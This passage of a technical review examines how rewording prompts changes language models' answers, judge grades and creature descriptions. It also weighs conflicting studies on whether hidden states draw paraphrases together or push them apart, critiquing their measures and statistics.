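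The changes were small when averaged over the five types. Accuracy for Gemma3-12B, the strongest of the nine models, fell from 56.7% to 55.5% on MMLU and from 82.5% to 82.0% on BBQ. Individual types sometimes had opposite effects. On BBQ, formal style raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy by 1.92% and synonyms lowered it by 1.6%. These are relative changes from a base of 41%, so each is less than one percentage point.

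The most striking change on a whole benchmark is a 6% relative gain for Falcon-7B-Instruct on MMLU when synonyms replaced the original words. The gain was statistically significant, but it amounts to about 1.5 points on a base of 24.9%. MMLU questions have four options, so the model was scoring at the level of random guessing, and the synonyms may have changed only how it guessed.

The researchers tested significance with a paired t-test. Each question gets a difference d, which is 1 if rewording turned a wrong answer into a right one, −1 for the reverse and 0 for no change. The test then computes

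t = d̄/(s/√n),

where d̄ is the mean difference, s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of questions. If rewording costs a model 20 correct answers and gains it 20 others, d̄ is zero and so is t. Chataigner and colleagues warn about exactly this. They report that answers on MMLU did change under rewording, but in both directions, so many of the tests were not significant.

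Some larger effects appear within individual subjects. Switching the voice lowered Gemma3-12B's accuracy on abstract algebra by almost 12% in relative terms. This result is hard to trust because many of the algebra questions may have changed in other ways too. In a check on one part of BBQ, human annotators accepted only 43% of the voice changes that the filters had passed.

Scoring may be a problem here as well. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 23.5% on the original MMLU questions, while the version without instruction training scored 46.6%. Instruction training is unlikely to destroy that much knowledge. More plausibly, the scoring missed correct answers, in which case it would also be poor at detecting small effects of wording.

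### Asking a model for a grade

Using a language model as the judge solves the scoring problem only if the judge's verdict doesn't depend on the wording of its own prompt. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does in five models: GPT-4o, GPT-oss-120B, Llama 3.3 70B, Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3-VL-30B. They took existing judge prompts and had Claude 3 Opus write four paraphrases of each. In one paraphrase, "Is the response understandable?" became a question about whether the response was "clear and easy to comprehend". They tested 33 combinations of dataset and grading task with each model and each of the five wordings, for a total of 825 conditions.

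At a temperature close to zero, agreement among the grades, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.89 when the researchers ran the same prompt five times. Across the five wordings, it averaged 0.40 in the results table, although the paper's text gives 0.24. Rewording the prompt therefore changed the grades far more than rerunning it did.

Ordinary sampling had an effect of about the same size. When the researchers ran one unchanged prompt repeatedly at a temperature of 0.7, kappa was 0.39. The comparison is rough because the repeated runs covered only 100 items per model. Still, a user who gets a different grade after rewording a request can't tell whether the wording or the sampling caused the change.

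Agreement was higher where the judge had something definite to check. Kappa averaged 0.69 when the judge rated whether an answer followed from the evidence, 0.47 when it compared an answer with a reference, 0.26 when it rated the overall quality of a dialogue reply, and 0.28 when it rated open-ended replies on a ten-point scale. The standard form of kappa treats a 7 and an 8 as complete disagreement, which lowers kappa on long scales. The ten human annotators who worked from the same reworded instructions reached 0.80.

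These results do not overturn the findings of Hua and colleagues. Their judge only had to decide whether a reply matched a known answer, and its verdicts agreed closely with the students'. A judge's verdicts can vary much more when it has to rate how good a reply is.

Averages again hid some of the variation. On three datasets with human ratings, the correlation between human and model grades was at most 0.02 higher with the best wording than with the original. The effect on model rankings was less predictable. Ranks changed in 43% of comparisons between wordings for the correctness of answers on SQuAD v2, a question-answering dataset, but in none for one set of dialogue replies. The rankings covered four models and used 100 items at a time, so a few changed grades could have swapped two models with nearly equal scores.

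The study also used an embedding model to measure how similar the wordings were. The paraphrases scored between 0.92 and 0.95, but their similarity did not predict how well the resulting grades agreed (r = −0.11, not significant). The range is too narrow to rule out a relationship, but the result shows that a very high similarity score does not guarantee the same verdict.

### Describing an alien in six wordings

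*AlienBench* (Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen, 2026) gave ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and several open-weight models, a more open-ended task than choosing an answer or assigning a grade. The basic prompt was "Imagine a creature that lives on an alien planet. Describe it in detail." Three language models then checked ten features of each creature, such as its symmetry, senses and way of moving, and counted how many differed in kind from those of Earth animals. For example, a creature that rolls gets a point for movement, but a six-legged one doesn't because it still walks.

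The researchers wrote five rewordings. For each, they collected ten descriptions per model at a temperature of 1.0, compared with thirty for the original. A model's average score differed between two wordings by a median of 1.21 points out of ten. Some of this is sampling noise. Under the original wording, a single model's scores had a standard deviation of about 1.7 on average. If the spread is similar under the other wordings, two averages of ten descriptions each would differ by about 0.6 points by chance alone, which is half the median difference observed.

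The rewordings had different effects. "Describe, in detail, a creature that lives on another planet" gave averages that differed from the original's by 0.49 points, about what sampling noise would produce. Asking the models to picture "an organism that lives on a planet other than Earth" and write a detailed description raised the scores of all ten, by 2.4 points on average. If wording made no difference, the chance of all ten moving in the same direction would be 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 1 in 500. This is very unlikely to be noise, even allowing for the fact that this rewording was picked from five.

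One other rewording, which asked for "a living being that evolved" on another planet, raised all ten scores. The three versions that kept the word "creature" had mixed effects. This pattern suggests that the noun matters, perhaps because "creature" implies an animal while "organism" also covers plants and microbes. If so, the models were responding to a small difference in meaning, and the prompts were not true paraphrases. Length is another possible cause, since the request to "write a detailed description" may have produced longer descriptions, which have more opportunities to score.

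Changing the request itself had a much larger effect than any rewording. When the prompt asked for a creature "as different from any Earth creature as possible", the average score across models rose from 4.1 to 9.3. The models' ranking was partly stable across wordings, with a median rank correlation of 0.75. Ministral 3 14B came first or second under all six wordings, and GPT-6 Luna came last under five.

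### How far the wording matters for each kind of task

Rewording a factual question that a model can answer reliably should rarely matter, provided the scoring recognises a correct answer in any form. Rewording is more likely to change the answers to harder questions, even when overall accuracy stays the same. It can alter graded judgements about as much as drawing a fresh sample does. In open-ended descriptions, some wordings are interchangeable, but others shift the content well beyond sampling noise, particularly when a substituted word has a slightly different meaning.

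These experiments provide much less evidence about manner, which matters most for a persona. AlienBench gives a warm description and a dry one the same score if the creature is the same. Personality questionnaires come closer to measuring manner, but they record how a model describes itself rather than how it writes.

The prompts that Hua and colleagues used for NarrativeQA show why correctness is a poor substitute. One presented the story as a gritty backstreet tale and asked for a clipped answer, another imitated a game show, and a third was worded like a military briefing. They counted as versions of one prompt because all three asked for the same fact, but a user hoping to get the same voice back could reasonably treat them as three different requests.

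## Whether a model's layers draw similar prompts together

Scoring replies measures how much rewording changes a model's output, but it doesn't show what happens to the reworded prompts inside the model. If the layers drew prompts with the same meaning together, a rephrased request would still reach nearly the same point in the model's latent space. Two studies of this report findings that seem to contradict each other. *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications* (Chytas and Singh, 2026) reports that prompts about one subject collapse into one region partway through a model. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) reports that the layers push prompts with the same meaning further apart.

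### Prompts about one subject gather together

Chytas and Singh worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. They gave it seven prompts about each of four fictional worlds: the Lord of the Rings, Narnia, Star Wars and Harry Potter. "Who is Gandalf the Grey?" and "What is the significance of Mount Doom?" have little wording in common, yet at layer 24 their hidden states were in almost the same place. In a two-dimensional plot of all 28 prompts, each world formed its own cluster. (The plotting method, t-SNE, keeps neighbours together but distorts distances, so the gaps between clusters in the plot say little about the gaps in latent space.)

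Other kinds of subject separated most clearly at other layers: 19 for programming languages, 27 for natural languages and 18 for literature. To choose the layer, the researchers averaged the hidden states of all the prompts on a subject, which gave them a centre for that subject. They then computed, for every layer,

separation = (average distance between centres) − (average distance from a prompt to its own centre),

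with a cosine measure of distance, and took the layer with the highest value. Some layer has to come out highest, so the existence of a best layer is not evidence of a collapse. It is more telling that the best layer stayed the same across three sets of questions about invented authors.

The centres carry information about their subjects. When the researchers passed the Harry Potter centre through the model's output matrix, the top tokens included "Hogwarts", "wizard" and "£", although none of the prompts contained a pound sign. The Lord of the Rings centre gave "Tolkien" and "Auckland", a filming location. The Narnia centre also gave "Tolkien", although C. S. Lewis wrote the Narnia books. Adding the centre for a different programming language at layer 19 made the model translate code into that language without being told to.

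The region at layer 24 determines what the reply will be about, but not what it will say. The Gandalf question calls for a description of a wizard, and the Mount Doom question calls for an explanation of a volcano. The difference between the replies must come from the small remaining difference between the two states, or from the states of earlier tokens, which the later layers still attend to. Similarly, all prompts that ask a model about itself could share a region without producing the same self-description.

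The clusters also contain smaller clusters. Python programs split into object-oriented and procedural ones, and English text split in two when the researchers combined two datasets with different styles. Arithmetic examples grouped by number of digits, then by addition or subtraction, then by the value added or subtracted. Whether two prompts are in "the same region" therefore depends on how finely one draws the boundaries, and a difference in style alone can separate them.

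### The contraction hypothesis

Chytas and Singh explain the clusters with the mathematics of contractions. A contraction is a map φ that shrinks the distance between any two points by at least a fixed factor c, which is less than one:

‖φ(a) − φ(b)‖ ≤ c ‖a − b‖.

A contraction map reduces the distance between any two points to at most c times what it was, where c is less than 1. After k applications, at most cᵏ of the original distance remains, so with c = 0.8, ten applications leave at most 11%. All points approach the same fixed point, which the map does not move, wherever they start. The hypothesis is that a model's layers act this way on prompts about one subject, and that the subject's attractor is the place where those prompts gather.

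To put this into practice, the researchers take the hidden states of a subject's prompts before the first layer and again at the layer where they gather. They look for a map of the form

φ(v) = Mv + t,

where M is a matrix and t a vector, which turns the early states into the late ones when applied over and over. The fit selects M, t and the number of repetitions that bring the predicted states closest to the real ones, and it allows only matrices that make φ a contraction. Chytas and Singh consider a single map of this kind a good first approximation for many subjects.

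A good fit would not show that the real layers contract, because the fitting procedure allows only contractions, and some contraction will always fit a tight cluster. For example, setting M to zero and t to the centre of the cluster gives a map that sends every prompt to the centre in one step, and its error is just the spread of the cluster. A good fit may therefore show only that the prompts end up close together, which the plot already showed.

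The fit also can't show how the distance between two prompts changes from layer to layer. For example, in a two-layer model whose hidden states are single numbers, the first layer could multiply by 2.5 and the second divide by 10. Two prompts that start 4 apart would then be 10 apart after the first layer and 1 apart after the second. The fitted contraction, which halves the distance at each layer, also turns 4 into 1, so it would match the starting and final distances perfectly even though the model's first layer pushed the prompts apart.

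Overfitting is another risk, because M has almost 17 million entries (4,096²) and each fictional world had only seven prompts. Mazurets, Barmak and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *LAG-XAI* when they fitted maps of the same form to pairs of paraphrased tweets. Maps fitted to a single topic ranked a true paraphrase above a false one 98% of the time on that topic and 59% of the time on new topics. Guessing would give 50%. One map for all topics reached 77% on new ones. Chytas and Singh wouldn't expect a Lord of the Rings map to work for Star Wars, so the fair test of their maps is new prompts on the same subject.

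A single contraction also cannot explain all the clusters. A contraction of the whole latent space has only one fixed point, so prompts about Gandalf and prompts about Luke Skywalker would end up in the same place. The researchers avoid this by fitting a separate map to each subject, but this assumes that the prompts are already sorted by subject, which is much of what needs explaining.

The last-token states of the researchers' two example questions also cannot meet their definition of collapse. That definition requires the average distance at the chosen layer to be far below the average distance before the first layer. Both questions end in a question mark, and Llama models add position information inside attention, so before the first layer both last-token states are just the embedding of that question mark. The distance between them is therefore exactly zero, and no layer can reduce it.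 For such prompts, the definition can only work with a different choice of tokens, such as an average over the whole prompt.

*Transformer Dynamics* provides more direct evidence of an attractor. It moved a prompt's states to points on a two-dimensional grid to test whether the prompt's path through the same Llama model would recover, and found attractor-like behaviour in the lower layers. However, the experiment used only one sentence, "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that.", so it can't show whether two different wordings converge.

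### Equivalent templates that move apart

Liu and Chu studied eleven models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 families, the largest with four billion parameters. They took 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets and put every question into twelve templates. One template gave only the question and the options, another began "Could you provide a response to the following question", and a third told the model it was a very helpful assistant.

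In Llama-3.2-3B, on ARC-Challenge, the distance between the hidden states of equivalent prompts rose from near 0 to about 70 across the layers. In some Pythia and GPT-2 models, the distance fell suddenly at certain layers.

To connect distance with output, Liu and Chu treat the part of the model above a given layer as a function. Its input is the hidden state h at that layer, and its output is log p(y | h), the log probability of a chosen next token y, such as the letter of the correct answer. Let h₀ and h₁ be the states of two equivalent prompts and Δh = h₁ − h₀ the difference between them. The gradient g lists how steeply the log probability rises at h₀ when each coordinate of h increases. For a small difference, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

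log p(y | h₁) − log p(y | h₀) ≈ g · Δh.

The product on the right equals ‖g‖ ‖Δh‖ cos φ, where φ is the angle between the gradient and the difference. A cosine is never larger than 1 or smaller than −1, so to first order

|log p(y | h₁) − log p(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖g‖ ‖Δh‖.

The change in log probability is at most the length of the gradient times the distance between the states. In the experiments, the gradient shrank with depth, but the distance grew enough that the bound tended to rise in all eleven models. Liu and Chu conclude that models are sensitive to wording because they disperse equivalent prompts instead of clustering them.

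### What a large bound allows

A large upper bound doesn't mean that the actual change is large. Suppose the gradient has length 0.1 and the states are 70 apart. The bound is then 7, which would allow the probability of the answer to change by a factor of e⁷, or about 1,100. If the difference between the states is at right angles to the gradient, the first-order change is zero. If it points in a random direction in a space of 3,000 dimensions, the cosine is typically about 0.018, and the probability changes by about 14%. Rewording doesn't move states in random directions, so the real change could be much larger, but we can't determine this from the bound alone.

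The bound can also be too small, because the first-order expansion holds only for small differences. Suppose the model gives the correct letter a probability of 99.9%, and rewording lowers that letter's score by 10. The slope of the log probability with respect to the score is 1 − 0.999, so the first-order estimate is that the log probability falls by 0.01. It actually falls by 3.1, which takes the probability down to about 4%. Liu and Chu acknowledge that the linear approximation may introduce errors, and a distance of 70 could be well outside the range where it holds.

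The formula also leaves out most of the prompt. It treats h as a single vector, and Liu and Chu describe the model as predicting from the state at the last position. Four of their templates end in "Answer:", and in the Llama models their last-token states are identical before the first layer, for the same reason as with the two question marks. The distance and the bound are both zero there, but the model can still answer differently because attention will bring the rest of each template into the last token's state. Part of the rise from near 0 therefore comes from differences that were in the prompts from the start but had not yet reached the state being compared, and is not evidence that the layers drive equivalent prompts apart.

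The templates may not be equivalent for a model predicting the next token. Four end in "Answer:", five in the text of the last option, and three in "A, B, C or D.", so 47 of the 66 possible pairs have different endings. After "Answer:", a letter is the natural continuation, while after the text of an option it could be a line break. A reader would see the same question in both cases, but the upper layers have to prepare different tokens. This may be why Liu and Chu found, in all but the two smallest GPT-2 models, that the template explained more of the variation in the next token's score than the question did.

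They also tried to show that distance causes the sensitivity. They ran one prompt up to a chosen layer, replaced its hidden state with that of an equivalent prompt, and ran the remaining layers. Then they compared the result with an ordinary run of the equivalent prompt. For Qwen1.5-4B on ARC-Challenge, the average difference in log probability was 2.49 without replacement, 1.66 when they replaced the state a quarter of the way through the layers, 1.06 at halfway and 0.73 at three quarters. In terms of probability, the typical gap shrank from a factor of 12 to a factor of 2. The gap shrank for every combination of model and dataset, and it shrank more when they replaced the state at a deeper layer.

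Replacing one prompt's state with the other's removes the distance between them, but it also brings in everything the other state contains, so this test does not isolate the effect of distance. After the final layer, the replacement would make the next-token probabilities identical for any two prompts, even unrelated ones. A better control would move a state the same distance in other directions and check whether the answer changed as much.

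Even when the two runs had the same vector at three quarters of the model's depth, the probabilities they gave the answer still differed by about a factor of two. This difference had to come from the states of the earlier tokens, which the upper layers were still attending to. Matching one vector partway through the model therefore does not determine the next token's probabilities.

Liu and Chu also found that, in most cases, typing errors moved the state furthest, followed by changes to spacing, capitals and punctuation, while replacing one to three words with synonyms moved it least. Typing errors may have more effect than synonyms because they break familiar words into unusual tokens. The results for reordering a template are unclear, because Liu and Chu report in the main text that misaligning the tokens moves the state more than replacing a word does, but report the opposite in the appendix.

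### Longer vectors, larger distances

A rise in straight-line distance can also come from the vectors getting longer. Two vectors of length L with an angle θ between them are

2L sin(θ/2)

apart. At an angle of 20 degrees, the distance is 0.35 if both have length 1 and 35 if both have length 100.

Hidden states get longer as they pass through a model. *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, a post from 2023, gives an average growth of 4.5% per layer in GPT2-XL, or roughly a factor of 8 over its 48 layers. The post's favoured explanation is that normalisation rescales the hidden state before each block reads it, so a component's size matters only relative to the others. A later layer can then overshadow what an earlier one wrote by writing something slightly larger, which is easier than cancelling it.

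*Transformer Dynamics* found growth in Llama-3.1-8B as well, using the last-token states of 1,000 Wikipedia passages. The steps from one layer to the next became longer, most steeply in the last third of the model, while successive states pointed in increasingly similar directions. Both can happen because a step of a given length turns a longer vector less. For example, adding a step of 0.5 at right angles to a vector of length 1 turns it by 27 degrees, while adding a step of 10 at right angles to a vector of length 100 turns it by only 6 degrees.

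Liu and Chu scaled every vector to length 1 when they studied an image classifier, but not when they studied language models. They trained the classifier, ResNet-101, and showed that it drew images of the same class together through three of its four stages before spreading them out again. For the language models, they used the plain difference between hidden states. The reported distance of 70 confirms this, since two vectors of length 1 can be at most 2 apart. Their contrast between an image classifier that clusters and language models that disperse therefore relies on two different measures. A distance of 70 would correspond to an angle of 41 degrees if both vectors had length 100, but 20 degrees if both had length 200.

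Length probably doesn't explain the whole result, though. If every hidden state became ten times longer and length didn't affect the rest of the model, the distance would be ten times larger and the gradient ten times smaller, so the bound would stay the same. This holds exactly only for the last step, where the model normalises the final state before scoring the tokens, but it probably explains why the gradient fell as the distance rose and jumped at layers where the distance suddenly dropped. But the bound grew with depth, so something other than length must have contributed, perhaps the differences between templates that attention carries into the final token.

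### Why different prompts never quite meet

Nikolaou and colleagues also found that distances grow with depth. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between their prompts was 0.001 at the first layer, 0.129 at the middle layer and 0.620 at the last. They did not correct for length either, so this growth does not show that the angles widened. The figures are also for the closest pair in a large collection, so they do not show how the distance between two equivalent prompts changes.

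The injectivity theorem, that two different prompts almost never reach the same state, rests on how the state depends on the model's weights. For any two prompts, the squared distance between their last-token states is a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, because every operation in a standard model is. Such a function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set so small that randomly chosen weights have zero probability of landing in it. It can't be zero for all weights, because some weights separate the two prompts, for example by making the final token attend to the first word where they differ. Randomly chosen weights therefore keep the prompts apart. The prompts also stay apart after ordinary training, because it can't move a continuous spread of possible weights into so small a set.

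The hidden states also retain the exact wording. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote an algorithm that takes the states of all the tokens at one layer and recovers the text one token at a time, trying candidates until the computed state matches the given one. It recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from GPT-2 Small without error. Recovering a prompt from its last-token state alone is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method to future work.

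None of this rules out a contraction. Multiplying every state by 0.001 brings all of them closer together without merging any two. The theorem implies only that differently worded prompts have different entry points, which could be near each other or far apart. The questions about Gandalf and Mount Doom can therefore be distinct points in one tight cluster.

### Paraphrases in a model trained to match them

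Sentence encoders, which are embedding models that developers train to place sentences with similar meanings near each other, give an idea of how close paraphrases can reasonably be. Mazurets and colleagues used an encoder from the Sentence-BERT family, scaled all vectors to length 1 and measured the angles between paraphrased tweets. The average was 44.16 degrees in one collection and 35.03 degrees in another, which consisted of tweets that linked to the same news page. These angles correspond to cosine distances of about 0.28 and 0.18. (The 27.84 degrees in the paper's abstract is a property of the fitted map and not an angle between paraphrases.)

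Some of these paraphrases are loose. For example, annotators accepted "Rhode Island welcome to the club" as equivalent to a report that the state's legislature had approved a gay marriage bill. Two nearly identical headlines about the wealth of the world's eight richest people were only 14 degrees apart. Cosine similarity ranked a true paraphrase above a false one 84% of the time, so the scores of the two groups overlap even in an encoder built to compare meanings. A chat model is trained mainly to predict the next token, which does less to bring paraphrases together. Its angles could be quite different, so they shouldn't be judged against the 44-degree figure.

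### How both results can hold

Chytas and Singh used angles to compare prompts on one subject with prompts on other subjects, at a layer they chose because it separated the subjects well. Liu and Chu used straight-line distances at all layers to compare the same question in different templates, but they did not measure distances between different questions for comparison. The invented numbers below show how one set of hidden states could produce both findings.

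| | Early layer | Later layer |
|---|---|---|
| Length of every vector | 1 | 100 |
| Angle between similar prompts | 60° | 20° |
| Angle between unrelated prompts | 70° | 60° |
| Distance between similar prompts | 1.00 | 34.7 |
| Distance between unrelated prompts | 1.15 | 100 |
| Ratio of the two distances | 0.87 | 0.35 |

Similar prompts appear to cluster across the model's layers. The angle between them shrinks to a third of its initial value, and their distance falls from 87% to 35% of the distance between unrelated prompts. The plain distance between them grows almost 35-fold, but here it mostly reflects the length of the vectors. The angle and the ratio are therefore better measures of whether a prompt has landed near its paraphrases.

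The papers' different measures may not fully explain why their results differ. Chytas and Singh also ran an experiment closer to Liu and Chu's, in which they combined single items from BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions, with ten different instructions for generating new data. At layer 16 of the model, prompts containing the same item clustered together, whichever instruction they contained. But in Liu and Chu's results, the template influenced the next token's score more than the question did.

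One possible explanation is that the middle layers mainly represent what a prompt is about, while the upper layers prepare the next token, which depends heavily on how the prompt ends. Another is that the ten prompts for one item contained the same text, so their states may have been close because of shared words rather than shared meaning. To tell these apart, researchers could measure the angles between the states of one set of prompts at every layer of one model. The set would need paraphrases that share an ending but few other words, and different questions in nearly identical wording. If the paraphrases were closer to each other than to the similarly worded questions, and the gap widened from layer to layer, that would be good evidence that the layers draw prompts together by meaning.

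## Whether closeness inside the model predicts the same answer

On average, across many paraphrases, two wordings of a request that are closer together inside the model are somewhat more likely to get the same answer. But some pairs are close together and get different answers, and others are far apart and get the same answer.

### Distance and the quality of a reply

Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*, tested the link with 100 user requests, each with ten paraphrases written by GPT-4 and checked by human annotators. Llama-2-13b-chat, an older 13-billion-parameter model from Meta, replied to all the wordings. A reward model then scored the replies on qualities such as helpfulness and safety. For each request, they picked the paraphrase with the worst reply and measured the straight-line distance between the last-token states of that paraphrase and the original request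 after layer 20 of 40.

Quality tended to drop more when the worst paraphrase was further away. The rank correlation was 0.36, so distance accounted for about 13% of the variation in the ranks. With only 100 requests, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.5.

This result compares different requests, using one paraphrase of each, so it doesn't show that the nearer of a single request's ten paraphrases get better replies. Fu and Barez also found that the worst paraphrase was further from the original than two paraphrases typically were from each other. But GPT-4 wrote all the paraphrases, so they may share a style that the original lacks. That would put the original some distance from all of them, including those that got good replies.

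Fu and Barez then trained Llama-3-8b and Mistral-7b to reply well even when an added vector shifted their hidden states. This raised the models' win rate under the least favourable wording by 0.5 to 4 percentage points compared with ordinary fine-tuning. The gain fits the idea that shifts in hidden states cause some of the drop in performance when prompts are reworded, although disturbing a model during training can also help for other reasons.

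In *Unnatural language processing*, Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023) asked two small models, OPT-350m and OPT-1.3b, for simple facts, such as which continent a place is in. Each kind of fact had about six human-written templates. For every pair of templates, the researchers directly measured how often the model gave the same answer and computed how much the active units in its multi-layer perceptrons overlapped. The two measures had a correlation of 0.66 in the smaller model and 0.60 in the larger one.

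This link is much stronger than the one Fu and Barez found, but much of it was present before the models processed the prompts. The similarity of the templates' input embeddings correlated with agreement at 0.53 and 0.58. Liu and Chu also report a positive link between an existing measure of prompt sensitivity and their first-order bound, which combines distance with how steeply the output changes.

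### True and false statements in unfamiliar wording

*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model's hidden states still separate true statements from false ones after rewording. The researchers trained two probes, one linear and one a small three-layer network, to make this separation from the hidden state at the last token of each statement. A third method, P(True), used the model's output instead. After six worked examples, the model had to judge whether a statement was true, and the researchers compared the probabilities of the two verdicts.

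They trained and tested new probes for each kind of rewording. A probe trained on ordinary sentences could fail on reworded ones merely because their states had moved. A retrained probe can adjust to the move, so a lower score suggests that true and false statements have become harder to tell apart in their new positions.

To measure how unfamiliar a statement was to the model, the researchers used its perplexity:

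PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σᵢ log pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th of the N tokens, given the ones before it. If every token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. For OLMo, a model with public training data, perplexity closely tracked how often a statement's word sequences appeared in that data.

The rewordings included typing errors, stray punctuation, inverted word order like that of the Star Wars character Yoda, translation into French and Spanish, and negation. Haller and colleagues describe them all as preserving meaning, but negation turns a true statement into a false one, and typing errors damage a sentence without paraphrasing it. They acknowledge that less common but natural phrasings would be a more realistic test, but say these are hard to generate automatically.

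On True-False, a set of simple statements about topics such as cities and animals, all three methods started with an AUROC of at least 0.96 for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The AUROC fell as perplexity rose, with standardised slopes of −0.43 for the linear probe, −0.46 for the non-linear probe and −0.64 for P(True). The model's own verdicts, measured by P(True), became less reliable along with the probes of its internal states.

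The slopes are hard to interpret beyond that. With a single predictor, a standardised slope normally equals the correlation, which can't go below −1, yet the paper reports −1.76 for the same model on MMLU, so the researchers must have used some other scale. The slopes can show that separability fell, and roughly where it fell faster, but not how much AUC falls for a given rise in perplexity.

Model size affected the internal and output-based measures differently. With the non-linear probe, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model showed the steepest decline of the ten models tested, but P(True) was slightly more robust in larger Llama models. Perplexity doesn't fully explain the declines, since translation lowered the AUC without measurably raising perplexity.

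Negation affected neither perplexity nor the non-linear probe's AUC. However, even if negating a statement moved it across the boundary between true and false, a retrained probe could learn the new arrangement. The method is therefore limited, because two wordings can have equally high AUCs while occupying different places in latent space.

Milder rewording does less damage. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) put each answer into five phrasings, for example by adding "Simply put" at the start. In the subspace that separated correct from incorrect answers, phrasing accounted for only 5.4% of the variance. The figure is low partly because researchers choose such a subspace for its sensitivity to correctness. Firmer evidence comes from a probe trained on the original answers, which still reached an AUC of 0.926 on reworded answers to questions it had not seen. Rewording a question in ordinary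 English is closer to these changes than to inserting typing errors, so Haller and colleagues' results probably overstate its effect.

### Counting ten apples

Examining one layer in detail can show how similar-looking states lead to different answers. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) gave small models a list containing "apple" ten times and asked how often the word appeared. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered 14 every time when the words were separated by spaces, but 10 when they were separated by commas.

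Venkatesh used the logit lens to see what happened inside the model before it answered. This method takes a hidden state from partway through the model, applies the usual normalisation, and multiplies the result by the output matrix, as though the state had come from the final layer. He recorded the highest-scoring number between 1 and 19. He compared five wordings of the instruction at layer 26 of 28, which turned out to be important.

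| Wording | Top number entering layer 26 | Top number leaving layer 26 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| "How many" | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| List first | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Tally | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Simple | 8 | 8 | 8 |

In this small comparison, the top number decoded on entering the layer was a poor predictor of whether two wordings would get the same answer. The original and "how many" wordings had the same top number but got different answers, while "how many" and "tally" had different top numbers but got the same answer.

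Hidden states with the same top number can still differ in how far 10 is ahead of 14. The multi-layer perceptron in layer 26 raised the score of 14 relative to 10 under both wordings, by 1.75 for the original and 1.06 for "how many". Perhaps 10 had a large enough lead under "how many" to stay ahead after the smaller increase. The two states could then have been close together but on opposite sides of a boundary, as in the earlier two-dimensional example. Venkatesh tested only one prompt per wording, so the pattern may not hold more widely.

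Formatting had a larger effect at this layer than the change to "how many". With commas, line breaks or vertical bars between the apples, the perceptron's contribution changed sign and favoured 10 by 2.1 to 4.1 points. Replacing the perceptron's output with its average from lists of ten different words changed the answer from 14 to 11, so the layer helps cause the error but isn't the only cause.

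Venkatesh trained a linear probe on 13 prompts that listed apples, and it could recover the right count at every layer after the first embedding. He argues that the model therefore holds the right count throughout but fails to use it. However, a longer list also makes a longer prompt, so the probe may have picked up the length instead of the count.

### One word with two meanings

Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, followed words such as "cloud" and "mouse" through all the layers of three models. They compared each word's hidden states in two sentences that used it in different senses. They also used the logit lens to compare the next-token probabilities at each layer by their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

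D(P‖Q) = Σᵢ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ/Qᵢ),

where Pᵢ and Qᵢ are the probabilities of token i in the two sentences. The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more.

For words with unrelated meanings, the median cosine distance in Qwen2.5-32B was 0.38 in the early layers, 0.63 in the middle and 0.42 in the late layers. In Llama-3.2-3B it was 0.48, 0.55 and 0.48, and in GPT-2 Small it also peaked in the middle. The KL divergence kept rising in all three models, so the predictions grew more different from the middle layers to the late ones even though the angle between the states shrank.

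Scott and colleagues' figures don't support their further claim that predictions differed most where the geometric separation was smallest. The late-layer distance was larger than the early-layer distance in Qwen and GPT-2, and about equal to it in Llama. The two senses also remained distinguishable. In Llama's late layers, the distance was 0.48 for words with two meanings, compared with only 0.19 for the same word in two reordered sentences, such as "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". The researchers had also excluded pairs whose next-token predictions were too similar, which partly explains the large divergence at the end.

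Some of the pairs, such as "The bank of the river was muddy" and "I need to go to the bank to deposit money", can't test meaning. The hidden state for "bank" in the first sentence can't reflect "river", which comes later, so any difference between the two "bank" states comes from "The" versus "I need to go to the". Pairs such as "The dark cloud" and "The data cloud" avoid this problem because the word that distinguishes the meanings comes before "cloud".

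Scott and colleagues also swapped the two sentences' hidden states at a given layer and let the model continue. After a late-layer swap, about 95% of the ten most likely next tokens matched those of the other sentence. This was to be expected, since little computation remains at that depth, but it confirms that a difference that looks moderate when measured as an angle can be enough to determine the next token.

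### Answers that end the same way

Angles can also be small when two texts disagree on a fact. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, studied methods that sample several answers from a model and treat disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. Some of these methods compare hidden states to tell whether two answers agree.

The researchers collected 491 pairs of answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in which one answer was right, the other was wrong, and both ended in the same four words. For example, one answer named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and the other named Jack Nicholson, but both ended with "the role in the film". In the final layer, the last-token states of the paired answers had an average cosine similarity of 0.869. Schulte and Rügamer found an average of about 0.2 between different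 Wikipedia passages in Llama-3.1-8B. The shared ending may not account for all of the similarity, because both answers also followed the same question.

High similarity is expected at that point in the text, because the next token after "in the film." is likely to be the same whichever actor the answer named. The name is still available in the states of earlier tokens. Closeness therefore fails to show factual agreement here, but it may still predict the next token.

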